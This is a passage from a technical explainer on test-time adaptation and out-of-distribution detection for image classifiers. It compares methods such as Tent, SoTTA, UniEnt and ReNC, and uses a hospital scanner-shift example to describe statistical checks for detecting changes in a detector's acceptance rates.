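Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain the failure. Normalisation subtracts the average of the current batch. If 90% of a batch has disease B, that average looks mostly like B, and subtracting it removes part of what identifies the disease. When the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, recomputing the statistics gave lower accuracy on corrupted CIFAR10 photos than leaving the model unchanged. Jang and Chung's method, DART, trains on labelled source batches with many class mixes to correct the resulting mistakes. It raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points at that ratio, and by 5.7 at a ratio of 10.

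#### When unknown inputs arrive too

*Open-set* test-time adaptation tries to update the model only on inputs from known classes, or to treat suspected unknown inputs differently. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) compares several of these methods on corrupted photos, half of them from unknown classes. The table shows results for CIFAR10, with either house numbers or CIFAR100 photos as the unknown inputs. Accuracy is the share of known-class photos labelled correctly when the model rejects none.

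| Method | Accuracy, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy, CIFAR100 | AUROC, CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 81.5% |

Every method improves accuracy on known photos, but most make house numbers harder to detect. SoTTA, which was designed for unknown inputs, has the largest drop in AUROC. UniEnt is the exception, because it makes the model less confident on inputs it classifies as unknown. Rejecting unknown inputs still lowers accuracy on known photos. At the threshold with the best average of rejection rate and accuracy, UniEnt rejects 90% of house numbers but labels only 65% of known photos correctly.

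The methods did much worse on corrupted ImageNet photos mixed with unknown photos from similar classes. With a ResNet-50, AUROC stayed between 39% and 54%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing, whether unknown photos made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the total. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown photos rose. For SAR, a method built for unstable conditions, it dropped from 29.6% to 18.4%. SAR did better with a vision transformer, a network that does not normalise across the batch, with accuracy between 54% and 56% and an AUROC of about 70%. The choice of network therefore mattered more than most differences between methods.

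ReNC, the method in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation*, relies on *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network's features to cluster tightly around one point per class. It reads these points from the classifier's weights and measures how close each target input is to the nearest one. It then splits each batch into a near group and a far group, treats the far group as unknown, and updates the model and the points on the near group. The results below count a known photo as correct only if the model accepts it and labels it correctly. House numbers are the unknown inputs, and there are as many of them as known photos:

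| Corrupted dataset | Known correct, before | Known correct, after | Unknown flagged, before | Unknown flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 63.5% | 77.0% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 26.3% | 41.0% | 91.7% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet | 11.6% | 36.7% | 82.0% | 97.9% |

Accuracy on the known classes improves on all three datasets, but each image takes two to three times as much computing time. ReNC also pushes the average prediction for accepted inputs towards equal class frequencies, which is wrong for a hospital where 90% of known patients have B. And because it splits every batch in two, it will flag some patients even when none has a new disease. The tests all include at least one unknown input for every five known ones, so they don't show how much this would matter when unknown inputs are rarer.

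Each adaptation update also makes the hospital's stored acceptance rates, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, outdated, because they describe the old model. Measuring $\mu_1$ again on source images would not help much, because the updated model is suited to images from the new scanner. $\mu_0$ may change too. In one of Li and Shelhamer's tests, a model that updated on batches of unknown photos became more confident about its wrong labels. An adapted classifier may diagnose better, but the hospital needs new labelled data to use it for counting.

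### Checks before trusting a correction

A hospital that keeps its models fixed can look for a scanner effect in several ways.

The hospital can run both scanners for a while and assign patients to them at random, so that both groups have the same mix of diseases apart from chance. Any difference in acceptance rate then comes from the scanners or from chance. If the rate is 74% on the old scanner and 58% on the new one, with 200 patients in each group, the difference of 16 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This check needs no labels and also helps to correct the estimate. The old scanner gives a share of 0.80 for the known classes, and solving $0.58 = 0.8\,m_1 + 0.2 \times 0.1$ gives their acceptance rate on the new scanner as 0.70, provided $\mu_0$ is the same on both scanners. The comparison cannot detect a change that affects both groups,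 such as younger patients or milder cases of B.

**The hospital can compare detector scores among confidently classified patients.** Suppose the detector accepts 96% of source patients to whom the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.95 for some disease. Based on its reference set, the hospital believes at most 5% of such patients in the target are unknown. Even if the detector rejected all of those, it should still accept about 91% of the group. If it accepts only 80%, unknown patients can't explain the drop. The hospital should compare patients with the same predicted disease, because the mix of A and B may have changed. This check can miss the problem if dark images also make the classifier less confident, since the affected patients then drop out of the comparison. That is likely for a detector based on logits, because the classifier's confidence is computed from the same logits.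 The check also fails if the classifier confidently labels patients with the new disease more often than it does the reference cases.

**Monitoring average predictions** is easy to automate, but the average can look normal even when the data has changed. Jang and Chung measured how far a classifier's average prediction was from equal class frequencies, after recomputing its normalisation statistics on each batch. The distance grew until one class was 20 times as common as the others, then shrank at more extreme imbalances, even though accuracy kept falling. The model had become less confident, which made its average look balanced. Average confidence fell steadily as the imbalance grew, so tracking both measures is useful. Neither can distinguish a change in how known classes look, such as images from a new scanner, from the arrival of a new class, such as a new disease.

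The hospital can darken or blur its labelled source images, submit them to both models and measure the acceptance rate for each disease. This shows which changes the detector is sensitive to before any new scanner arrives. In Li and Shelhamer's experiments, thresholds chosen on four kinds of corruption were also the best ones for 15 others, so the hospital can use simulated changes to learn about changes it did not simulate. But all of those corruptions were artificial, and a real scanner may differ in ways the hospital did not think to test.

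The hospital can label a small random sample of patients from the new scanner. Of 30 patients, about 24 will have a known disease, and the detector will have accepted about 17 of those 24. If the acceptance rate were still 90%, the chance of 17 or fewer acceptances would be less than 1 in 100. Thirty labels are therefore often enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, but not one from 90% to 85%. Only two or three of the 30 patients will have A, so a change that affects only that disease could go unnoticed. The hospital can add patients whose diagnosis another test has confirmed, as long as the detector played no part in selecting them. If the detector accepts 70 of 100 such patients, and they have the same mix of A and B as the target, the new $\mu_1$ is 0.70 with a margin of about ±0.09. Using this value in the linear correction brings the known share back to 0.80, but the margin on $\mu_1$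 alone leaves a range of roughly 0.70 to 0.94.
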